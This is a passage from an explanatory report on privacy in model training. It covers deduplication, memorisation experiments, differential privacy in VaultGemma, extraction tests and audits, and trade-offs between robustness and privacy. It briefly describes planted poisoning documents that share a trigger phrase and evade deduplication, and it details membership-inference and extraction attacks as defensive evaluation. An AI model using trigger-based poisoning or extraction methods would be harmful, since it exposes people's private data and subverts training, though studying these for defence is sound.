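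| Original and nine versions, 4 tokens replaced in each | 87% |
| Original and nine versions, 32 tokens replaced in each | 68% |

Replacing four tokens spaced evenly through a sequence was enough to evade a 50-token deduplication rule. Such variants also occur in ordinary data. In the Pile, almost 30 per cent of the repeated sequences that Shilov and colleagues examined had at least one other version with no more than four tokens replaced.

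A later version of the study appeared in *Nature Communications* in January 2026. According to Imperial College London's *AI models may retain and expose sensitive personal data despite industry safeguards* (2026), a copy with 10 per cent of its text altered contributes 60 to 80 per cent as much to memorisation as an exact copy. One original and nine such copies would then contribute about as much to memorisation as six to eight exact copies.

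MinHash would not find them either, at least with the settings used for C4. If someone changes ten well-spaced words in a 104-word document, the two versions share only 50 of their 150 distinct runs of words, a similarity of 0.33. A lower threshold would catch more altered copies but would also delete more documents that merely resemble each other. Other methods compare meaning instead of wording, and Joshi and Smith cite research in which these reduced memorisation further. But they may still miss a diagnosis that appears in both a letter and a summary of it if the two have little else in common.

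### The same secret in a larger corpus

The effect of duplicated text depends on both the number of copies and the amount of other text in the training data. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) inserted book passages, invented biographies, chats and test questions into web text at random, from 0 to 256 times each. They trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens, along with matching models without the insertions for comparison.

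With the same number of copies, the models trained on 500 billion tokens memorised less on nearly every test. The larger models memorised more, and needed fewer copies to do so. Enlarging both the corpus and the model may therefore do little to reduce memorisation.

This appears to conflict with the poisoning experiments in the first section, where the effect depended on the number of planted documents and hardly at all on their share of the data. One possible reason is that those experiments trained larger models on the larger datasets. The goals also differ, since learning to produce gibberish after a trigger is much easier than learning a particular person's date of birth.

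The order of the data also had a strong effect. When Wei and colleagues inserted the texts only in the first quarter of training, the final model had not measurably memorized them. When they inserted the texts only in the last quarter, the model memorized more than when they spread them evenly. Placing sensitive text early requires no extra resources, but the tests give only a lower limit on what a model has memorized.

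With 16 copies of a person's biography in 100 billion training tokens, an attacker who knew all but one detail of the biography could almost always use the 8-billion-parameter model to pick that detail from a list. An attacker who knew only the person's name did much worse. Rewording the copies didn't protect people, since attackers who knew only the name did better when the model was trained on many different paraphrases of a biography than when it was trained on exact copies.

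### Secrets that occur once, and hostile inputs

Deduplication leaves at least one copy of each text in the training data. In the Hubble experiments, a single copy of a test question was enough to raise accuracy on some tests. Lee and colleagues say that models should never be trained on data such as bank passwords and medical records, and that deduplication won't make such data safe.

Deduplication also offers no privacy guarantee, because a developer can count the copies a program removed but not the ones it missed. Differential privacy provides a guarantee, though undetected repeats weaken it.

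Deduplication does very little against hostile inputs. It doesn't make a model harder to fool with an altered image or a hidden instruction. It would stop an attacker who planted 250 identical documents, but the documents in the poisoning experiments each began with different text and shared only a short trigger phrase, so neither of the C4 programs would have removed them.

### A criterion for deduplication

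*Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes deduplication as standard practice but an engineering compromise, because thorough matching takes too much computing for datasets with trillions of tokens. "We deduplicated the data" can therefore refer to anything from a rough pass to a thorough one. A criterion needs figures, as in this invented example for the hospital that trains a language model on patients' reports.

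| Part of the criterion | Entry |
|---|---|
| Exact matches | Any passage of 25 tokens or more. Telephone numbers, e-mail addresses and patient numbers count at any length |
| Near-duplicates | Reports with a Jaccard index above 0.8, measured on five-word runs |
| Permitted appearances | Two per passage over the whole of training |
| Exceptions | Standard texts, such as a legal notice, once someone has checked that they contain no patient data |
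| Check before training | A new search of the final training data finds nothing over the limit. The program also finds 95 per cent of 1,000 planted copies with two words changed in every hundred |
| Check after training | With prompts of 50 and 450 tokens, the model completes no more passages from training reports than from comparable reports held back from training, allowing for chance |

The hospital uses 25 tokens because Lee and colleagues found no accidental matches at that length. But they studied web text, and doctors use many standard phrases, so the list of exceptions may become long. The hospital can replace the extra copies of telephone numbers and e-mail addresses with invented ones, as Joshi and Smith did, and keep the rest of the report.

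The limit applies to how many times the model trains on a document, not how many copies are in the data file. Developers often sample some sources more heavily than others and make several passes through the data. If the hospital samples each report twice per pass and makes three passes, the model trains six times on a report stored only once, which is triple the limit of two. To stay within the limit, the hospital would have to sample each report once per pass and stop after two passes.

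No published experiment shows that two appearances are safe. In the Hubble experiments, four copies of a Wikipedia passage in 100 billion tokens had a detectable effect on the larger model's loss, although an effect on exact continuations appeared only at 16 copies. The hospital has far less text, so its model may memorise a report after fewer appearances. If the model fails the last check, the hospital can lower the limit to one, add more public text or train with differential privacy, all of which require retraining.

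The planted copies test whether the program can find duplicates. Without them, a search that finds none could mean either that the data are clean or that the program missed the duplicates. The hospital can run this test and count the remaining repeats before it pays for any training.

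## VaultGemma, a language model trained with differential privacy

Even thorough deduplication leaves one copy of every text, and nobody can predict what a model will reveal from that copy. Differential privacy limits what the model can reveal, whatever the text contains. In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a language model with 1 billion parameters that anyone can download. Its developers used differential privacy throughout pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from general text. In the model card, Google called it the largest open language model trained this way at the time of release. According to *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (McKenna, Huang and colleagues, 2025), the largest earlier private models had hundreds of millions of parameters.

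### Two datasets that differ in one sequence

The definition compares two training runs. Let D be a dataset and D′ the same dataset without one unit. Training involves random choices, so each dataset can lead to many different models. If A is the training algorithm and O is any set of possible models, A satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy when

Pr[A(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D′) ∈ O] + δ

for every such pair of datasets and every set O. The inequality must also hold with D and D′ exchanged. In other words, adding or removing one unit may change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε, plus a tiny allowance δ. If both numbers were zero, no unit could have any influence and the model would learn nothing.

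McKenna and colleagues define the unit of privacy as everything one person contributes, but VaultGemma's unit is a sequence of 1,024 tokens. For that unit, Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) report in *VaultGemma* an epsilon of at most 2 and a delta of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰.

### What an epsilon of 2 allows

The definition directly limits membership inference. Let O be the set of models that would lead an attacker to conclude that a certain sequence was in the training data. The probability of O without the sequence is then the attacker's false-positive rate, and the probability with it is the share of members the attacker catches. Since e² is 7.39, an attacker with a false-positive rate of 1 per cent catches at most

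7.39 × 1% + δ ≈ 7.4%

of the members. This holds for any attack, including ones that nobody has invented yet, and for an attacker who has the model's parameters.

Suppose the attacker examines 1,000 sequences from the training data and 1,000 others, with ten false alarms. At an epsilon of 2, the attacker can expect to identify at most 74 training sequences, which would be 88 per cent of the 84 flagged. This epsilon keeps the number of exposed sequences low, but an attacker could still be fairly sure about those few. At an epsilon of 1, the maximum falls to 27 training sequences, or 73 per cent of those flagged.

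In March 2025, NIST published *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (SP 800-226; Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025), which gives guidance on reading such numbers. In the public draft, Near and Darais (2023) wrote that an epsilon of 1 or less gives strong protection in most cases. The evidence is less clear for values between 1 and 20, which many organisations have used. VaultGemma's epsilon is at the lower end of that range. The final text may differ in detail from the draft. In NIST's news release, reprinted by Quality Digest, co-author Gary Howarth says the changes made the draft's language more precise.

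Two epsilons are comparable only if their deltas are the same. Near and Darais describe a procedure whose epsilon is 1.45 with a delta of 10⁻² and 4.39 with a delta of 10⁻²⁰. VaultGemma's delta is very small, so its epsilon would have been lower if Google had used the more common delta of 10⁻⁵. For the same reason, the true limit at a 1 per cent false-positive rate is probably well below 7.4 per cent.

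Delta also has to be small compared with 1/n, where n is the number of records in the dataset. A program that publishes one randomly chosen record in full satisfies the definition of differential privacy whenever delta is above 1/n. VaultGemma's 13 trillion training tokens make about 12.7 billion sequences, so 1/n is about 0.8 × 10⁻¹⁰, slightly less than its delta. Its published epsilon and delta alone would therefore not rule out such a program. VaultGemma avoids this danger because its training algorithm adds noise at every step and never publishes a record. This is a good reason to name the algorithm in a criterion along with epsilon and delta.

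### One step of DP-SGD

That algorithm is DP-SGD, short for differentially private stochastic gradient descent. Ordinary training calculates how the parameters should change to reduce the loss on a batch of examples, and DP-SGD hides each example's part in that change. One step of VaultGemma's training went as follows:

1. **Sampling.** The program selects each sequence with the same small probability, independently of the others. On average it selected 517,989 of the 12.7 billion, or one in about 24,500.
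2. **Clipping.** It calculates a separate gradient for each selected sequence and shortens any gradient that is longer than a fixed limit C. With C = 1, it divides a gradient of length 5 by five and leaves a gradient of length 0.4 alone.
3. **Noise.** It adds up the clipped gradients and adds a random number to each of the billion coordinates. The random numbers have a standard deviation of σ × C, with σ = 0.614.
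4. **Update.** It divides the total by the batch size B and uses this noisy average to adjust the parameters.

If gᵢ is the gradient for sequence i and Z is a list of independent random numbers with a standard deviation of 1, the noisy average is

g̃ = (1/B) × (Σ clip(gᵢ) + σ × C × Z)

Clipping is necessary because noise of a fixed size could not hide an unusual sequence with an enormous gradient.

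The noise alone would be too weak to protect a sequence. Along the direction of one sequence's gradient, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.614, while the sequence contributes up to 1. An attacker who saw the update and knew that the sequence was either in that batch or not in the training data at all could often tell which. But the program selects each sequence in only about four of the 100,000 steps, and the attacker doesn't know which ones. Random sampling therefore provides much of the protection, and a developer who loads the data in a fixed order can't claim the same epsilon.

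Random sampling produces batches of different sizes, but the hardware works best with fixed ones. Google's 2,048 chips each processed four sequences at a time in 64 rounds, which left room for 524,288 sequences per step. The program filled spare places with padding, or dropped sequences if it had selected too many, and the developers accounted for this when they calculated the privacy guarantee.

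That calculation is called accounting. The simplest method adds up the epsilons of all the steps, so with 100,000 steps each could have an epsilon of only 0.00002. Google's software tracks the whole distribution of possible privacy losses and computes a much lower total for the same noise. A developer can do the calculation before training, because it depends only on the noise, the sampling probability, the number of steps and the chosen delta.

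The total already covers the roughly four times the model trains on each sequence. DP-SGD differs here from deduplication, where each additional pass through the data undoes some of the benefit.

### Sequences, documents and people

Sinha and colleagues state that repeated sequences count as separate units of privacy, so the privacy accounting does not cover copies of a text that appear in the dataset as separate sequences. Google's developers sampled documents from better sources more often, up to seven times in the worst case and fewer than three times for most sources.

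Under the group bound, the guarantee for k units together has an epsilon k times as large. With two copies of a unit, epsilon is 4, and an attacker with a 1 per cent false-positive rate could identify up to 55 per cent of the members. This limit is the false-positive rate multiplied by e raised to the power epsilon, so with three copies it already exceeds 100 per cent and no longer restricts the attacker. With five copies, epsilon is 10 and the multiplier is about 22,000. A document that Google sampled seven times has an epsilon of 14, even if it appeared only once on the web.

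A vacuous bound doesn't show that the model has memorised the text. The group bound applies to any differentially private algorithm and doesn't account for how DP-SGD samples data. The chance that two of five copies ever fall in the same batch is only about one in 600, so a calculation specific to five copies would probably give a much tighter bound. Sinha and colleagues don't report such a calculation, so readers have only the group bound.

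Splitting a long document weakens its privacy protection, just as copying it does. Google's program cut long documents into pieces, so a report of 5,000 tokens fills about five sequences, each with its own guarantee. If the same name and diagnosis appear in all five, the epsilon for that diagnosis is 10. The developers kept sequences short to save computing and make room for larger batches. Shorter sequences also shrink the unit of privacy, although epsilon and delta per sequence stay the same.

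People are even harder to protect, because information about one person may be spread over many pages. Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain in Google's announcement, also titled *VaultGemma*, that the model essentially lacks a fact that occurs in a single sequence, but can generally provide one that many sequences contain. They say that protecting each user's data as a whole would be better where developers know which data belong to whom. Developers usually don't know this for text from the web.

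Near and Darais consider the unit of privacy more important in many ways than epsilon. They give the example of taxi records, where a guarantee for each trip hides any single journey, but the data can still reveal the address of somebody who goes home by taxi every evening. They recommend protecting all of a person's data by default. VaultGemma's guarantee, an epsilon of 2 for 1,024 tokens, is rather narrow by comparison.

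### How much noise, text and computing

The noise in step 3 is the same size whether a batch contains a thousand sequences or half a million. After the division by B, the noise in the average gradient is

noise-batch ratio = σ / B

With the clipping norm C set to 1, the noise in the averaged gradient has a standard deviation of σ divided by the batch size. For VaultGemma this is 0.614/517,989, or about 1.2 × 10⁻⁶. With a batch of 1,024 and the same σ, it would be about 500 times as large. A bigger batch therefore lets the model learn more from each step, but it needs more computation. It also raises the chance of selecting each sequence, which requires a somewhat larger σ to keep the same epsilon.

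McKenna and colleagues worked out how to balance these effects. They trained language models with 4.5 million to 778 million parameters at 18 noise levels and recorded the loss during training. From these results they estimated the loss for any combination of model size, number of steps and noise-batch ratio. The computing that a training run needs is roughly

C_total = 6 × M × B × S × T

where M is the number of parameters, S the length of a sequence in tokens and T the number of steps. For a fixed amount of computing, a program can list the possible combinations of M, B and T, calculate the noise that each needs for the chosen epsilon, and pick the one with the lowest predicted loss.

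Such relations between size, data, computing and loss are called scaling laws, and those for private training differ greatly from the usual ones. With 10²² operations, the best private model has about 100 million parameters, while under ordinary scaling laws it would have about 10 billion. Developers train on roughly 20 tokens per parameter without privacy, but the best ratio is typically between 1,000 and 100,000 when epsilon is between 1 and 10. VaultGemma is in this range, with about 53,000 tokens per parameter. Its 100,000 training steps processed about 53 trillion tokens, counting repeats, and used about 3 × 10²³ operations.

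With data from 100 million people and an epsilon of 1, McKenna and colleagues found that more computing brought little or no improvement beyond about 10²⁰ operations, at which point the best model has 114 million parameters. To improve the model further, the developer needs data from more people or a higher epsilon. Raising epsilon alone also brings diminishing returns. Even at an epsilon of 1,000, which gives no meaningful protection against membership inference, the best ratio of tokens to parameters was closer to the ratio for an epsilon of 1 than to the ratio for ordinary training.

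These results imply that developers using DP-SGD should decide on the privacy unit, epsilon and delta, and count how many units they have, before using the scaling laws to choose a model size. Developers often choose the size first and look for ways to make the model private later. McKenna and colleagues estimate that training with well-chosen settings takes 5 to 100 times less compute than common alternatives for similar results.

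VaultGemma's final loss was within 1 per cent of the value predicted by the scaling laws. Sinha and colleagues had refined the method by running each configuration with seven learning rates and fitting a curve to find the best rate. But loss measures only how well a model predicts text, so a developer can't use the scaling laws to determine whether a model will be good enough for a particular job.

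### The cost in accuracy

Sinha and colleagues compare VaultGemma with two models trained without differential privacy, Google's Gemma 3 1B and OpenAI's older GPT-2, from 2019. The table shows each model's percentage of correct answers.

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.78 | 71.34 | 51.10 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 26.45 | 38.31 | 39.78 |
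| HellaSwag (choosing the right ending) | 39.09 | 61.04 | 47.91 |
| PIQA (everyday physical problems) | 68.00 | 77.37 | 70.51 |
| SocialIQA (social situations) | 46.16 | 49.28 | not given |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 62.04 | 68.75 | 61.80 |
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 11.24 | 39.75 | 6.00 |

Google is slightly generous in concluding that private training now produces models about as useful as non-private ones from roughly five years ago. GPT-2 is almost six years older than VaultGemma, yet it scores higher on three of the six tests they share, with a 13-point lead on ARC-Challenge. VaultGemma does little better than guessing on that test, since most of its questions have four possible answers.

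The gap to Gemma 3 is largest on TriviaQA, at 28.5 points. A model can answer trivia questions only if it has stored the facts, many of which are rare in the training data. This fits Feldman's theory that models need to memorise rare examples to be accurate. DP-SGD suppresses rare facts whether they are public, such as the date of an obscure battle, or private, such as somebody's date of birth.

Differential privacy may not account for the whole gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3, because Gemma 3 also has a newer design and training method. Comparing VaultGemma with a model that has the same design and data, but was trained without clipping and noise, would more accurately measure the performance lost to privacy. A developer with the budget should train two small, otherwise identical models, one with clipping and noise and one without, before committing to a full run, and should set a minimum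 accuracy for the intended task as well as a maximum epsilon.

### Two tests for memorised text

Google tested VaultGemma for memorisation by giving it the first 50 tokens of a training passage and checking whether it produced the next 50. Diwan, Wang and Alabi (2026) used almost the same test in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, but took their passages from a public benchmark based on the Pile.

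| | Google's test | Diwan, Wang and Alabi |
|---|---|---|
| Passages | About 1 million samples from the training data, spread evenly over its sources | 14,460 passages that reportedly occur at least five times in the Pile |
| Exact continuations by VaultGemma | None detected | 7.6% |
| Continuations with up to 10% of tokens wrong | None detected | 12.7% |
| Models without differential privacy | Memorisation detected in every Gemma version tested | 10.9% exact for Gemma 2 2B, 10.7% for Llama 3.2 1B |

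Both results can be correct. Most passages in a huge random sample probably occur only once or a few times, and the guarantee covers such passages best. Diwan and colleagues looked for repeated text, for which the simple group bound gives no useful limit. They agree that their results don't violate the guarantee.

A random sample can also miss memorised sequences. If none of a million randomly chosen sequences is memorised, the true rate could still be as high as three in a million at the 95 per cent confidence level, or about 38,000 out of 12.7 billion sequences. Google's result is strong evidence that VaultGemma rarely repeats ordinary training text, especially since the same test detected memorisation in the other Gemma models, but it can't prove that VaultGemma has memorised nothing.

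This explanation is weaker if the passages have many copies in the training data. VaultGemma completed about 1,100 of the benchmark's passages. If each had ten copies among the training sequences, a random sample of a million sequences would contain about one copy in total, and finding none would be unsurprising. With 100 copies each, Google should have found about nine. Either the passages have fewer copies than that, or the two tests differ in some other way, such as how Google spread its samples over sources.

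Differential privacy had a modest benefit in the second test. VaultGemma completed 30 per cent fewer passages than Gemma 2 2B, which has a similar training recipe but about twice as many parameters. Larger models memorise more, so size may explain some of the difference. Llama 3.2 1B is closer in size but was trained on different data. With answers of 75 tokens instead of 50, VaultGemma completed 4.3 per cent of passages, 45 per cent fewer than the 7.8 per cent Gemma 2 2B completed. When Diwan and colleagues allowed five attempts with some randomness in the output, the rates rose to 9.8 per cent for VaultGemma and 13.6 per cent for Gemma 2 2B.

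### How far to trust the second test

The study is a short workshop paper, and its main uncertainty is VaultGemma's training data. The data are not public, so Diwan and colleagues couldn't check whether or how often the benchmark's passages appear in them. A passage that occurs five times in the Pile could be absent from VaultGemma's 13 trillion training tokens or occur 5,000 times in them.

Even the number of times these passages occur in the Pile is in doubt. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025) uses passages from the same benchmark and describes them as occurring only once in the training set. If that is right, repetition in the Pile can't explain why VaultGemma completed them, although repetition in Google's own data still might. Someone could settle this by counting again, since the Pile was public.

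Some of the 1,100 passages may also have been predictable. Diwan and colleagues excluded passages that repeat themselves or whose ending is already in the prompt, but they had no comparison set of similar text the model had never seen. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* cites research suggesting that clues in a prompt can inflate estimates of memorisation. Such clues are unlikely to explain at least one case, in which VaultGemma was given the first half of a SHA-1 hash, a 40-character code calculated from a file, and produced the second half. There are about 10²⁴ possible second halves, so the model must have seen that code.

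The paper's finding about personal data is much weaker. Diwan and colleagues gave the model 200 prompts, such as "Email address of {name} is", each containing one of ten common first names, and searched the web for the details it produced. In two cases they found a real person. They say that this is not calibrated evidence of memorisation. A model that has learned how organisations form their e-mail addresses will sometimes produce a real one without having memorised it. They could have estimated how often this happens by giving the same prompts to a model whose training data excluded those people.

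### Checking a guarantee by attacking it

A privacy audit tests whether a claimed epsilon can be true. The auditor plants canaries in some training data, keeps similar ones out and tries to tell them apart in the finished model. Rearranging the limit on membership inference gives

ε ≥ ln((share of members caught − δ) / false-positive rate)

Suppose the auditor catches 100 of 1,000 planted canaries and wrongly flags 10 of the 1,000 that were left out. These rates of 10 and 1 per cent suggest an epsilon of at least ln(10), or 2.3, which would contradict a claimed epsilon of 2. But the counts are small, and the true rates could plausibly be 8.2 and 1.8 per cent. If the canaries are treated as independent, the auditor can say with 95 per cent confidence only that epsilon is at least 1.5, which is consistent with the claim.

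An audit can reveal an error, such as a program that fails to add noise in some rounds, but it can't prove a privacy guarantee, because a weak attack will give a low estimate of epsilon for almost any model. Near and Darais warn that private algorithms are easy to get wrong and advise developers to use well-tested software libraries instead of writing their own.

Canaries that appear once test only what the guarantee already covers, so an auditor has to repeat some of them to test beyond it. Nemecek and colleagues did this in their study of DNA models, planting canaries at several fixed repetition rates. For a model like VaultGemma, an auditor could plant different canaries once, twice, five and seven times. The results would show whether text that Google sampled seven times is as exposed as the simple group bound allows, or nearly as safe as text sampled once.

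Extraction tests need a similar worst-case set that includes the most repeated passages, the most unusual passages and the longest prompts an attacker could use. All three can increase measured memorisation, according to *Beyond Disclosure* (2026). VaultGemma accepts up to 1,024 tokens, about twenty times the length of the prompts in either test.

### Private fine-tuning of an ordinary model

Few organisations can train a language model from scratch, and fewer can do it with DP-SGD. Most would instead fine-tune an existing model privately on their own data. *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (Sinha, 2026) presents JAX Privacy, Google's library for this, which the VaultGemma developers also used. The threat model covers only attackers who want to extract the fine-tuning data.

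The privacy guarantee from private fine-tuning doesn't cover the pretraining data. If the original model has memorised someone's telephone number from the web, private fine-tuning won't remove it. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues warn that calling the fine-tuned model "private" can create a false sense of security, particularly when anyone can download the original model and study its parameters.

Whether this matters depends on whom the organisation has to protect. The hospital in CNIL's example wants to protect its patients, which private fine-tuning does. But the model could still leak personal data from the public text, so the hospital couldn't call the whole model anonymous. It could instead start from VaultGemma, which Google recommends for sensitive fields such as healthcare, and accept a weaker model.

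If the hospital fine-tunes VaultGemma without differential privacy, the guarantee for the web data still holds, because nothing done to the model afterwards can weaken it unless the same data are used again. The patients' reports, however, have no protection. Someone who reads only that the hospital's system is "based on a differentially private model" would probably assume that the reports are protected too.

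A small dataset makes private fine-tuning harder. If the hospital has 20,000 patients and uses 1,000 of them in each step, it selects each patient once every 20 steps instead of once every 24,500. Random sampling then provides much less privacy, so each step needs more noise. Fine-tuning can compensate because the model already handles language well and has less to learn. McKenna and colleagues cite many studies in which private fine-tuning performed strongly.

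The hospital also has to protect each patient as a whole, not just each report. It can keep at most ten reports per patient, a method that Near and Darais call bounding contributions. If it guaranteed an epsilon of 2 only for each report, a patient with ten reports would have an epsilon of 20 under the group bound. Guaranteeing an epsilon of 2 for each patient requires more noise. A lower limit on reports reduces the noise but discards more data about patients with chronic illnesses, who may be the patients the model most needs to learn from.

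Trial runs count toward the total epsilon, because epsilons for separate uses of the same data add up. If the hospital trains ten models with an epsilon of 1 each and releases the best, the simple total is 10. It should therefore test its settings on public or invented reports and run DP-SGD on the real ones as few times as possible.

### What a privacy criterion must name

According to NIST, some sellers of privacy software claim that re-identifying people in a dataset will be impossible, and the new guidelines are meant to help buyers judge such claims. The phrase "trained with differential privacy" is also too vague to judge. The table lists what a complete criterion must include, with VaultGemma's published values and an invented example for the hospital.

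| Part of the criterion | VaultGemma | Hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Epsilon | At most 2 | At most 1, including trial runs on real reports |
| Delta | At most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | At most 10⁻⁶, a fiftieth of 1 in 20,000 |
| Unit | One sequence of 1,024 tokens | Everything in one patient's file |
| Repeats | Each copy is a separate unit, and documents may appear up to seven times | At most ten reports per patient, and all of them belong to the same unit |
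| Stages covered | Pretraining, but not the tokenizer | Fine-tuning only. The original model has to pass a separate extraction test |
| Worst-case test | None in Google's report, which uses broadly sampled passages | Invented patients with ten reports each, all containing the same secret |

VaultGemma splits text into tokens with the same tokenizer as earlier Gemma models, which Google built without differential privacy. The tokenizer's vocabulary of 256,000 entries comes from real text, so an unusual string that has its own entry must have been fairly common in that text. The privacy risk is small, but the privacy guarantee doesn't cover it. The guarantee also doesn't cover the original data on Google's or the hospital's computers, so the model's epsilon makes no difference if someone steals the patients' files.

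Each of the hospital's invented patients contributes as much data as one unit can. With an epsilon of 1, an attacker with a 1 per cent false-positive rate should catch no more than 2.7 per cent of them, even though each secret appears ten times. If the hospital planted only one report per invented patient, it could miss a fault in the program meant to group reports by patient. It should also search the real files for text about one patient in another's record, such as a mother's diagnosis in her baby's file, because the guarantee counts mother and baby as two people.

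All these entries except the test results can be set before training. The hospital can also calculate the noise and estimate the accuracy on public text. If the estimate is too low, it can collect more data, choose a simpler task or justify a higher epsilon. It should make that decision before it sees how much better the model would be without noise, and write down what a higher epsilon would allow an attacker to do.

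## Classifiers trained for both robustness and privacy

The bank in the earlier example needs a classifier that forgers can't easily fool. It trains the classifier on photographs of customers' identity cards, so it also has to keep outsiders from finding out whose cards it used. These aims can conflict. Adversarial training, which trains a classifier on attacked images, can make membership inference easier, and DP-SGD can make a classifier easier to fool.

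### Membership inference on robust classifiers

*Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples* (Song, Shokri and Mittal, 2019) tested six ways of training robust classifiers. Three train the network on images altered by attacks. The other three calculate a provable upper limit on the loss under any permitted change to an image, and train the network to lower that limit. The datasets were face images of 38 people, small pictures of clothing, and CIFAR-10.

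The attacker guessed that an image was in the training data if the classifier's confidence in the correct label was above a threshold. Song and colleagues gave training and test images equal weight, so random guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. They chose the threshold that gave the most correct guesses. In a second version, the attacker first altered the image to mislead the classifier and then measured its confidence in the correct label. The table shows the results for CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255.

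| Training method | Accuracy under attack, training images | Accuracy under attack, test images | Attacker is right, original images | Attacker is right, altered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0% | 0% | 57.43% | 50.86% |
| Adversarial training by Mądry and colleagues | 96.08% | 46.61% | 74.89% | 75.67% |
| Variant with a penalty for large changes instead of a fixed budget | 40.56% | 25.92% | 67.16% | 64.24% |
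| Variant that penalises differences between outputs for original and attacked images | 76.06% | 46.50% | 61.18% | 67.08% |

Robust training forces the classifier to give the same answer everywhere within the budget around each training image, but its answer often changes within the budget around new images. An attacker can therefore alter an image and check whether the predicted label changes. Guessing "training image" if the label stays the same and "test image" if it changes would be right for 96.08 per cent of the training images and 53.39 per cent of the test images, or 74.7 per cent overall. This rule uses only the labels and does almost as well as the best attack in the table.

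Two further experiments support this explanation. When Song and colleagues adversarially perturbed only half the training images, the attacker was right 67.20 per cent of the time. They also retrained the network without ten training images, one from each class, and repeated this with other images until they had tested 60. Removing an image changed the robust classifier's confidence on that image more than it changed the ordinary classifier's.

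The attacker was also right more often when the training budget was larger, 75.67 per cent of the time at 8/255 compared with 66.54 per cent at 2/255. A developer who trains for larger changes than the threat model requires therefore gives up some privacy as well as accuracy. The choice of method matters at least as much. The last method in the table is as robust on test images as the method of Mądry and colleagues, but the attacker was right 8.6 percentage points less often.

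Song and colleagues conclude that all six methods increase the risk, but in their results the three provable methods reduced it on the clothing pictures. The attacker was right 57.12 per cent of the time against the ordinary classifier and at most 52.67 per cent against the three provable ones. Those three classifiers had learned the task poorly, with only 75 to 90 per cent accuracy on their training images, so the attacker could infer less from them. On the faces, which they learned much better, one of the provable methods raised the attacker's accuracy from 55.85 to 76.05 per cent.

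Averages like these don't show how many people an attacker could identify with confidence. A stronger attack on the robust CIFAR-10 classifier was right 68.88 per cent of the time for one class and 90.57 per cent for another. *Systematic Evaluation of Privacy Risks of Machine Learning Models* (Song and Mittal, 2020) warns that average results may severely underestimate the risk, and proposes a risk score for each record. The bank would need such a score for every customer, since the EDPB requires the likelihood of extraction to be insignificant for each person.

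### Overfitting in adversarial training

Because the attacker exploits the gap between training and test images, regularisation that narrows this gap can improve both robustness and privacy. Song and colleagues added a penalty that pulls the classifier's scores for original and attacked images closer together. On the faces, accuracy under attack rose from 77.63 to 88.52 per cent, and the attacker's success rate fell from 68.83 to 63.14 per cent, which is still worse than the 55.85 per cent for the ordinary classifier. On the clothing pictures, the attacker did little better than guessing, but clean accuracy fell by almost 4 points.

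They also tried dividing all the classifier's scores by a constant, which lowers its confidence without changing any labels. This made their attack less successful, but it is weak protection because an attacker who knows the constant can reverse the division, and the rule based on surviving labels works as before.

Adversarial training is particularly prone to overfitting. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) found that after a certain point, further training keeps lowering the loss on attacked training images but raises it on attacked test images. For one CIFAR-10 classifier with an L2 budget of 128/255, early stopping reduced the error rate under attack from 31.1 to 28.4 per cent. With early stopping alone, the 2017 method of Mądry and colleagues matched the best methods of the time.

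To stop at the right moment, the developer has to attack a separate set of validation images repeatedly during training. The ordinary validation loss measures performance on unaltered images, so it may not show the problem. The developer shouldn't use the test images for this, because choosing the version that does best on them would make the final result look too good.

More training data makes early stopping less important. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) reports that without extra images, robustness on CIFAR-10 peaked at around the 86th of 400 passes through the data. With 20 million computer-generated images, it peaked at the end of training. But if a bank trains an image generator on its customers' cards, the generator may also memorise them, so the bank has to test both the generator and the classifier.

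### Privacy measures that rely on fragile features

Some regularisation methods meant to protect privacy make a classifier easier to fool. In *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy*, Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026) studied model inversion attacks on face-recognition networks, assuming the attacker knows the parameters. They counted an attack as successful if a separate network recognised the person in the reconstruction.

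The tests covered three defences that aim to limit how much a network stores about its private training images. Two add a penalty during training, and the third, TL-DMI, uses the private images to adjust only part of a network that has already learned from other data. For one network, TL-DMI reduced the success rate of image reconstruction from 88.2 to 19.0 per cent, while accuracy on unaltered images fell only from 95.8 to 91.1 per cent. But when an attacker could change each colour value by up to 0.0005 of its range, accuracy dropped to zero, compared with 89.9 per cent for the undefended network. Across the three defences, accuracy under such small changes predicted the success of reconstruction almost perfectly.

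Torp and colleagues attribute this to the features that a network relies on. Robust features, such as the shape of a nose, mean something to people, so an attacker can turn them back into a recognisable face. Fragile features are patterns too faint to see, which help classify a photograph but don't produce a useful portrait. To test this explanation, they reversed adversarial training by altering a photograph of one person slightly towards another and training the network to label the result as the second person. The rate of successful reconstructions fell from 84 to 6.5 per cent.

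These networks had little robustness to begin with. With the usual budget of 8/255, every network in the comparison, including the undefended ones, had an accuracy of zero. The networks did differ at some smaller budgets, but these were all below 1/255, the smallest possible change in an ordinary image file. The experiments are therefore better evidence of what networks learn than of how much practical security a developer would give up.

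Protection against reconstruction also doesn't imply protection against membership inference. Torp and colleagues trained a network on faces with randomly shuffled names, which it could learn only by memorising. The reconstruction attack failed, but the network gave the assigned name for 99.6 per cent of the training photographs and 0.1 per cent of new ones, so anyone who had a photograph and its assigned name could tell almost perfectly whether it was in the training data.

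### Does DP-SGD make a classifier easier to fool?

Differential privacy limits membership inference directly, but early experiments suggested that it weakens robustness. *Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (Tursynbek et al., 2020) found that networks trained with DP-SGD could be easier to fool than ordinary ones, though networks trained with a lot of noise seemed to be an exception.

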